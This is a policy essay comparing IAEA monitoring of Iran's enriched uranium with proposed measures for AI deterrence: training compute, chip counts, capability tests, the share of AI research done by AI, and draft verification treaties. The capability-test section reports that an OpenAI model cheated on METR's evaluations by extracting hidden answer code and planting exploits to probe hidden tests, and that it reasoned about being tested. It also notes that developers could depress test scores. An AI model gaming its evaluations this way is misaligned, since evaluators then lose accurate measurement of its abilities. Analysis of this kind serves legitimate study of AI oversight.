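Inspectors have never seen the plant and don't know exactly where it is, or whether it contains uranium or is operating. In February 2026, Iran told them only that the plant had been "subjected to" military attacks. The agency then offered to go through the design documents elsewhere, for example at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Iran did not take up the offer, and in November 2026 the agency wrote that it was "increasingly concerned".

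Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), though one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. Iran had stored UF6 enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels there before the attack. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency thought a large amount of the 60% enriched uranium was still in the tunnels, and in June he called this the "widespread impression".

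If both beliefs are right, Iran would have its most highly enriched uranium next to a hall meant for centrifuges and could move the material between them without a truck appearing outside. By Goldston's figures, one cascade of IR-6 centrifuges would then need about 50 days to enrich enough uranium for each bomb.

But there is little evidence that the plant works. Iran stated an intention in its letter, and Israel bombed Iran the next day. The hall may well have been empty. If it was, Iran could have removed much of the suspicion by showing inspectors the drawings in Tehran. It may have refused because the drawings would reveal the location of a hall that the bombs had missed.

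### What leaders point to instead

Trump has tied his threat to a site rather than to a quantity of uranium. In September 2026, he said he was ready to strike Pickaxe, a fortified underground site near Natanz, if a threat arose, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), summarising Bloomberg. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, names Pickaxe as one of two key sites not attacked in June 2025. The other is Taleghan 2, at the Parchin military complex.

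Trump's condition is much vaguer than a limit of 250 kg of UF6. Iran doesn't know whether he would count a new tunnel entrance, a delivery of centrifuges or the start of enrichment as a threat. Other governments would have to rely on American intelligence to learn of one, and that intelligence seems limited. In November 2026, the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

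Israeli Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar has focused on Iran's conduct towards the inspectors. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* quotes him as saying in June 2026 that the refusal to cooperate and grant access "cannot continue". He was calling for a referral to the Security Council, not announcing an attack. As a trigger for an attack, a refusal of access would be easier for the public to check than Trump's condition, because the agency reports every quarter which sites its inspectors have entered. The drawback is that Iran could cross such a line without enriching any uranium, and has been doing so since 2025.

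Satellite images are the best public substitute for inspections, and the IAEA now depends on them too. On 6 February 2026, it told Iran that it had seen regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Three weeks later, it also reported activity at Natanz and Fordow. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) called the activity "regular and unexplained". The agency wrote that it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the work without access.

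Anyone can buy images that can show a crew clearing an entrance or putting a roof on a building, so a threat against rebuilding itself would be fairly easy to check from outside. But rebuilding would be a poor guide to the danger, because a crew making a ruin safe can look much like one reopening a plant. The images also wouldn't reveal the 60% uranium. The whole stock amounts to about 650 kg of UF6, less than the weight of a small car, so a truck leaving the tunnels could be carrying all of it or a load of rubble.

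Iran's threats have also become harder to check. According to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, officials raised the prospect of enriching to 90% in November 2026. In 2023, inspectors detected even a few particles enriched to 83.7%. Today they could not verify an Iranian announcement of 90% enrichment, and the IAEA would probably not find out if Iran reached that level secretly.

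### Threats and refusals

Iran and its critics each blame the other for keeping inspectors out, and together their accusations describe a cycle. Attacks stop the inspections. Without inspections, nobody can rule out work on a bomb, and fear of a bomb leads to new threats, which give Iran a reason to refuse inspections.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. In June 2025 and again in February 2026, the IAEA itself suspended inspections when the bombing began.

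Iran also gave its reason for refusing in its letter of 2 February 2026, where it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and said that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation. Grossi cited Article 3 of the safeguards agreement in his reply the next day and said that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the end of "perceived threats". The United States and Israel attacked less than four weeks later, so the threats Iran had complained of were real. On 3 November, Iran wrote again, this time about the American president's public threats against its nuclear facilities.

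It is less clear that fear of attack is Iran's main motive. Iran did admit inspectors to intact sites while it kept them out of the bombed ones, which fits the safety argument. But it has added more conditions. Grossi said in November 2026 that the Cairo agreement had dealt with Iran's practical worries, such as contamination and the safety of the ruins, and that Tehran now wanted a broader political agreement first. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors would get no access until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended for good. Those conditions include the lifting of sanctions and the release of frozen assets, which go beyond protection from attack. Iran therefore appears to be using access partly to win concessions, though two wars would have hardened its terms in any case.

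Iran has alleged that inspections help its attackers. Gharibabadi said the request to see the damaged plants was "probably" meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. At the end of November, according to Okaz, Iran argued that information gathered by inspectors could be used in new attacks. As reported, neither statement included evidence that inspections had helped the attackers.

Iran's concern that inspections could help its enemies is still reasonable. An inspector at Fordow could establish whether the bombs had wrecked the centrifuges, and the agency's reports go to every member, including the United States. In its November 2025 resolution, the Board also asked for the locations of the uranium. If Iran has moved some of it to a place its enemies don't know about, an honest declaration would give them a target. After the American reward offer, Grossi promised Iran that the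 agency would protect all confidential information, but he can't withhold locations that the Board has told him to report.

However, Iran's silence protects only uranium that it has moved, because the agency has already publicly named the Isfahan tunnels. Iran would have had to declare any transfer out of them. Both the Iranian worry and the Western suspicion are therefore strongest if Iran has hidden part of the stock.

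The claim that missing measurements lead to attacks has the weakest evidence. Bloomberg reported in The Business Times that military action had twice followed IAEA findings. In a letter to foreign ministers, Araghchi made a similar complaint about the June 2025 resolution and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. In 2026, the agency issued its report on 27 February and the war began the next day.

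That timing proves little. The report was the regular quarterly one, and the agency had told Iran about the traffic at Isfahan three weeks earlier. Grossi had attended talks between the United States and Iran on 26 February, and technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week. A change in the stockpile figure can't have set off the war either, because the agency had published no new figure since September. Uncertainty about the uranium may well have made the attack easier to justify, but it had existed for eight months, so it doesn't explain the attack's timing.

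The Board meeting of November 2026 did not change either side's position. Grossi told reporters on 18 November that the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there had been little or no progress, according to the Greek site Newsbomb (2026). On 29 November, Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the agency could not demand to inspect the bombed sites while unwilling to condemn the attacks on them.

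Grossi has partly done that. On 13 June 2025, he reminded the Board that, under resolutions of the agency's member states, any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and international law. He would lose support in Washington if he explicitly condemned Israel or the United States, and the condemnation would not by itself make the sites safe to enter.

Grossi argues for small technical steps that don't have to wait for a political settlement. In October he suggested to the Security Council that the two sides return to the Cairo agreement. He is right that Iran's legal duty has not lapsed, but it has not led to a single measurement of the 60% uranium in 17 months. Examining the Isfahan drawings in Tehran would be an easy first step, since nobody would have to enter a bombed building. Grossi said on 18 November that Iran did not yet agree that technical steps could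 come first.

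## What could be measured for a threat over AI development

Israel's threats lost their public measure when inspectors could no longer reach Iran's uranium. Some AI policy researchers now propose similar threats over advanced AI, for which governments have never had such a measure. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that if a great power tried to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project or threaten to, because whoever controlled such AI might dominate everyone else.

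This arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by IAPS, says the sabotage could include cyberattacks on foreign data centres and strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure used to train AI models. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the idea, compares it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on that programme as a precedent. It adds that the arrangement can be stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

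### The trigger its authors propose

Hendrycks would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. His example, quoted in David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), is "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt.

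Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. If the recursion went faster than Hendrycks expects, a rival might not notice in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. Abecassis also points out that AI already speeds up AI research and each new model will speed it up a little more, so a rival may never find a single step that clearly justifies an attack.

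He also finds a circularity in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is meant to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but until a state has inspections, it can't monitor the line that the threat depends on. Israel did not face this problem, because Iran had accepted inspectors under a safeguards agreement nearly four decades before Netanyahu drew his line.

Another early criticism came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the three warned that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. A public measure could reduce that danger, but it would not address another objection, which one of the three raised in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wrote that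 the threat "just isn't credible", because he doubted that either the United States or China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

People also disagree about how exact the trigger has to be. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which has no agreed definition, would not work.

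A vague line might still restrain a rival, especially if the two governments talk regularly about what it covers. But it would lack the public check that made the IAEA's figures useful to Israel.

### Why uranium was usable

Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a kilogram in one cylinder can't also be in another, so stocks, additions and removals have to balance. The amount also changed slowly enough for quarterly reports to be useful, although by 2025 they were barely frequent enough. Governments had an agreed way to judge the danger from the amount. They treated 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, and that number stayed the same from year to year.

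An AI model lacks the first of these properties because it is a file of numbers. A thief can copy it without removing the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". A state that stole a finished model would gain its abilities without training one itself.

Anyone who wants a number for AI therefore has to measure something other than the amount of AI a country has, such as the computing that went into a model, the hardware, the model's test performance, or how much AI research the AI does.

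### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. In simplified form:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Training compute is nearly as well defined a quantity as a weight of uranium. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Someone with access to the machines and their logs could check every term in this calculation.

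The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous AI is much less stable than the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, because developers keep finding training methods that get the same result from less computing. The table assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and shows how the uranium needed for a bomb would shrink if weapon designers improved at the same rate.

| Time from now | Compute for the same model (FLOP) | Uranium-235 per bomb at the same rate of progress |
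|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 25 kg |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 kg |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 kg |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 kg |

A government might set its red line at a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP because it fears the kind of model that such a run produces today. A year later, a rival could train an equally capable model with a third of the computing and stay well below the line. The government would then have to lower the line to keep covering such models. The IAEA never had to make that kind of correction, because the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb did not fall during its inspections in Iran.

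A government could lower its line on a published schedule, by about 24% a quarter in this example. The schedule would depend on an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which a rival could dispute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 27 over three years. The factor would be 8 at a twofold rate and 125 at a fivefold rate. As the line fell, it would also catch more developers who had no dangerous plans.

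Training compute also leaves out much of what happens to a model after training. Abecassis notes that developers can then extend its abilities considerably, for instance with scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. Even the developers cannot fully predict the effect. Adding scaffolding to an old model could make it more dangerous without increasing its training compute.

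### Chips and power

Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because other states could monitor these and, if necessary, stop them.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with him about much else, but they describe the same vulnerability. Frontier AI development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, which makes them easier targets than Fordow was.

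Inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters. Quarterly reports would miss little, because a company needs time to build a large site. Hardware is the closest of the four candidates to uranium for speed and ease of measurement.

Outsiders can learn less about danger from a chip count, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, much as the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An inspector who knew only how many chips the imaginary data centre had could work out that it can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter. That is enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the operators might not have carried out any.

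A limit on hardware would loosen over time for the same reason as a limit on training compute, and faster chips would loosen it further. A developer could also spread the chips over many smaller sites, which would make them harder to count and to attack. Abecassis points out that saboteurs would have to reach different kinds of hardware run by different organisations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

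A red line on chip manufacturing would avoid some of these problems. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a powerful state could cut off deliveries of the most advanced chips for months or even years, because their production is easy to disrupt. But a limit on manufacturing applies only to new chips. Companies could keep using the ones they have, and better algorithms would make those chips more useful every year.

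AI companies already run large data centres, so a threshold low enough to leave a wide safety margin might require them to switch machines off, as well as deterring them from adding more. Governments find it easier to demand that a rival stay where it is than to demand that it give something up. Abecassis acknowledges that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Capability tests

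Tests measure what a model can do, which is closer than its hardware to what governments fear. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment published a sketch of how tests could show that a model had reached a "tripwire", a capability that calls for a response. One test might have a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests are expensive and hard to run, so developers would start with cheaper ones. A model that failed those would very probably fail the difficult test too. IAEA inspectors ration their laboratory analyses in a similar way.

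Many cheaper tests produce scores that are useful mainly for ranking models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points in November 2026. Governments have no agreed way to convert such a score into a degree of danger.

The "time horizon" developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a more meaningful unit. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A threat could in principle specify a time horizon in hours.

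If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% each quarter (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68). Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew by 49% between the IAEA's February and May 2025 reports. But Iran was adding a roughly constant amount, so another 134 kg in the following quarter would have increased the stock by only 33%. After a year at these rates, the stock would have almost tripled, and the time horizon would be eight times as long.

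Governments could cope with that speed if the measurements were precise. The 1% laboratory error on Iran's 408.6 kg was equal to about three days' production. Measurements of time horizons have far larger errors, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and the decision changed the result enormously:

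| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval | Over a 40-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The 40-hour line is hypothetical, but any line between 12 and 270 hours would have the same problem. In 2013, Netanyahu and Yadlin disagreed about which forms of Iran's 20% uranium to count, and the two totals, 167 and 280 kg, differed by a factor of 1.7. The highest and lowest time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24, which is about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Even the confidence interval under METR's standard rule, from 5 to 40 hours, covers a year of progress at that rate.

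METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its tasks are too short to support an estimate of 270 hours, and it had already reached the limits of the same suite with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks.

The standard rule makes sense for a fair test, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. A government worried about danger might prefer a different rule, because breaking into the hidden part of a test takes skill, and a model willing to use that skill against its testers is hardly less alarming than one that solves the task honestly. Both rules are defensible, so governments would have to choose one before making a threat.

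METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This answered almost exactly the question behind Hendrycks's trigger, but it relied on expert judgement, which a rival government can reject more easily than a measured weight of enriched uranium.

Developers benefit from high test scores today, but they would want low ones if a high score could lead to sabotage of their data centre. They could lower a score by giving the model poor instructions or fewer tools. Unlike the weight of a uranium cylinder, a model's score could also change because the model recognises that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

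### The share of AI research done by AI

The fourth candidate matches Hendrycks's trigger most directly, and AI companies have begun to publish figures for it. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

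By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic had found no area of the work it measured in which Claude was fully autonomous.

Anthropic measures all this itself, using internal records that include workplace chat messages on Slack. The company decides what counts as a piece of research and when AI is leading the research rather than helping with it. Outsiders can't repeat the count, just as they couldn't repeat the IAEA's weighing of Iran's uranium, but the IAEA's inspectors did not work for the plant's operator.

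OpenAI instead estimates how often its coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, complete research work without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate in October at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These success rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which measures how much of the work Claude leads.

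The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company that gave its agents equal numbers of each would report a success rate of 52%. If only a fifth of the tasks were monitoring, the same agents would score 36%. A company that wanted to stay under a red line could lower its reported rate by changing which tasks it counted.

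Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. Anthropic says that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That many AIs are therefore already at work, and whether the line has been crossed depends on whether their research is "fully" automated. A company could avoid crossing it by having an employee approve each result, even if the approval became a formality. Iran made a similar adjustment in 2013, when it kept its stock below 250 kg by converting part of its uranium gas into oxide.

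AI can also speed up its own development long before it works without people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in a risk report. METR later studied Anthropic's progress with access to internal data and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mainly as an assistant. This acceleration would not have crossed a red line set at full autonomy.

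The speed-up itself is very uncertain, which makes it harder to use as a trigger. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR calculated the estimate with Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress. In informal polls on Slack, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, though METR has found that answers to such surveys are often unreliable. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to protect confidential information.

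### Whether any candidate is good enough

A measure of AI development could be useful even if it were imperfect, as the uranium measure was. Experts disagreed about how much uranium a bomb requires, and the published figures were always somewhat out of date. Netanyahu's 250 kg limit still became a focal point, and Iran appears to have stayed below it for a time. A round number such as 10²⁶ FLOP could work the same way if both sides could check it.

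Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the measures to improve once governments need them. They suggest verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI. They argue that if recursion proves too late a trigger, the same arrangements would let states agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. If the law also fixed the definitions, companies' figures would at least be comparable.

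Of the four candidates, large concentrations of chips look the most usable. Inspectors could count the chips and check a developer's declared training compute against their capacity. Capability tests could then show whether the limit needed to come down. Governments would have to renegotiate the limit every year or so, which they never had to do with the IAEA's significant quantity, but it would still be easier to check than a limit that depends on the meaning of "fully automated".

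A limit on hardware would not catch a sudden improvement in algorithms, even if chips were counted better. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, and he worries that sudden shifts could take a rival by surprise.

Governments that share his doubts could rely less on threats. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States reduce the danger of an AI race by becoming more resilient. A country that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack based on an uncertain measurement.

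A government that tied its threat to a limit on chips would face a problem that the limit on uranium mostly avoided. Iran had little civilian use for more uranium enriched to 20% by 2013, so a growing stock was suspicious in itself, whereas a data centre usually grows because the company has more customers. The government might have to choose between attacking a site that was only serving customers and letting a rival cross the line unpunished.

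## Who could measure AI development, and what that would change

As of late 2026, no agency has the right to enter a rival state's AI data centres and count the chips. Several bodies test AI models or audit the companies that make them, but they mostly work in friendly countries and see what the developer agrees to show them.

### Who tests and audits AI today

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Neither institute had legal power to demand a model when it was founded, so both rely on agreements with developers. The institutes publish results for particular models but no regular figure for a whole country.

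If a foreign developer has released a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, either institute can test it without asking the developer. In September 2025, the American centre published an evaluation of models it had downloaded from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre could learn about the models DeepSeek had chosen to release, but not what the company was training next.

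Cooperation with a developer doesn't guarantee deep access. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that evaluators generally get "black box" access, meaning they can question a model and read its answers but can't inspect its training data, algorithms or weights.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, evaluate the model, and seek fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must be able to tell the Office how many operations they used in training. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and the European Commission must publish a list of these models.

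This is the closest thing to a public measure with a set threshold, and it applies to American and Chinese companies alike. But the public sees only the list, not the training compute. The Act doesn't cover AI used solely for military or national security purposes, and a company can avoid it by not offering its model in Europe, so a government worried about a rival's secret project would learn nothing about it from the Office.

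Private evaluators such as METR see only what a company agrees to show them, and the company may limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a training run in progress, and so would be more like an IAEA inspector. But the company can presumably end the arrangement, whereas Iran's safeguards agreement has no expiry date.

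The same month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord that also provides for outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or test method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable. Beijing would also have little reason to trust auditors chosen by American companies.

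Only the US-China dialogue connects the two main rivals directly. In September, the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The channel could prevent a panic after an accident, but each government would learn only what the other decided to report.

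### Counting chips and checking their use

Verifying an agreement to limit AI would mean finding out where the chips are, how they are used and what the AIs trained on them can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research. Proposals for locating the chips usually involve a registry.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents (one equals the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip) and would ban any cluster of more than 16 outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft forbids training altogether.

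That margin would shrink quickly. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, about 2 after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which would be much more intrusive than anything the IAEA does.

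New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. Finding the chips already sold is harder. Governments would have to combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and their own intelligence. Without a starting count of those chips, a registry would have the same gap as the IAEA's knowledge of Iranian centrifuges after 2021.

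To check how chips are used, inspectors could do a version of uranium accounting. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the operator declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same result, and use power meters and other sensors to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing:

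unexplained computing = computing estimated from sensors − computing in the declared work

The difference is subject to measurement error, as it is for uranium. A data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter. If its sensors were accurate to 5%, the operators could hide 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the margin of error. That is 16 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft but much too little for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the method suits a high limit better than a low one.

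Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to verify compliance on its own: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Many of the technical layers don't exist yet or haven't been tested against someone determined to cheat.

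Another obstacle is that inspectors with full access could steal what they inspect. Harack proposes that the developer's hardware produce a digital fingerprint of each computation without revealing its content. The developer would later take the data to a neutral data centre guarded by both states. There, the fingerprint would show whether the data is the original, and code that both sides have examined would test it and release only the result. The British institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have run a simpler demonstration on existing hardware. Harack thinks this approach could be used widely for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

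Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as fast-improving algorithms and training spread over many small sites. The estimate seems technically plausible, but somebody would have to pay for the work years before any agreement needed it.

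### A draft treaty and its veto

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any state could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site. If the request were approved, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

The weak point is that approving an inspection takes a consensus of the treaty's council. At first the council consists only of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

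If the council is deadlocked, the draft leaves states with their own intelligence and the option of force. A state with "credible evidence" of forbidden AI development could sabotage the hardware or, as a last resort, bomb it. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. The attacker would have to publish which activities and assets it was targeting and the conditions under which it would stop. Israel had published nothing so specific before it attacked Iran. But the attacker would not need inspectors to find a violation first, and the same vetoes could block the council's review afterwards.

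The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Its head could release detailed results of model tests to the public, but the draft does not require the body to publish figures regularly. Third countries would probably know less about AI development than they knew about Iran's uranium in early 2025.

The authors acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

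### An IAEA for AI

Many proposals go further and call for an agency modelled on the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents, because they combine legal duties with technical inspections. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), hardware would report its computing directly to such an agency, which could lower the limit on computing as algorithms improved.

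*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common objections: that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA is a failure. It points out that the IAEA also started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Today 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency, and the paper says most assessments rate it as remarkably successful.

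The IAEA measured Iran's most dangerous uranium very well for years, but it could not make Iran keep the agency's cameras running or let inspectors back in. An AI agency would also need the consent of those it inspected.

A stronger objection is that software is harder to measure than chips, which inspectors can count. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that IAEA inspections rest on measurable quantities, and that an AI agency without such quantities would "transfer the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". Copying individual tools is more promising than copying the agency, and Krawec (2026) goes through them one by one in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Cameras and seals could work for chips much as they do for centrifuges, but there is no equivalent of weighing a cylinder of uranium, because models can be copied.

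The bargain behind the IAEA, inspections in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, is also hard to reproduce for AI. Scher and colleagues propose offering chips to countries that join and denying them to those that don't. That might persuade a small country, but it would do less to persuade the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, or China, which is building its own supply chain.

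The IAEA has never had to inspect a great power the way it inspected Iran. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors. Washington and Moscow instead checked each other's missiles under bilateral treaties. Those treaties are probably a better model than IAEA inspections for the two countries that matter most in AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several proposals combine features of the IAEA and other bodies, such as the UN's climate panel and civil aviation organisation. Such a hybrid might be easier to set up, but a threat of force would depend on inspections.

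### Two rivals and one published figure

Suppose Southland is building AI data centres and its rival, Northland, fears the result. An agency counts the chips in Southland's declared data centres and publishes the total every quarter in H100-equivalents. Northland announces that it will use force if the total passes one million.

Southland starts the year with 700,000 chips and adds 12% a quarter, while its algorithms become three times as efficient over the year. The last column of the table shows how many chips the same training would have taken with January's algorithms.

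| Report | Chips counted | Equivalent with January's algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| April | 784,000 | 1.03 million |
| July | 878,000 | 1.52 million |
| October | 983,000 | 2.24 million |
| Following January | 1,101,000 | 3.30 million |

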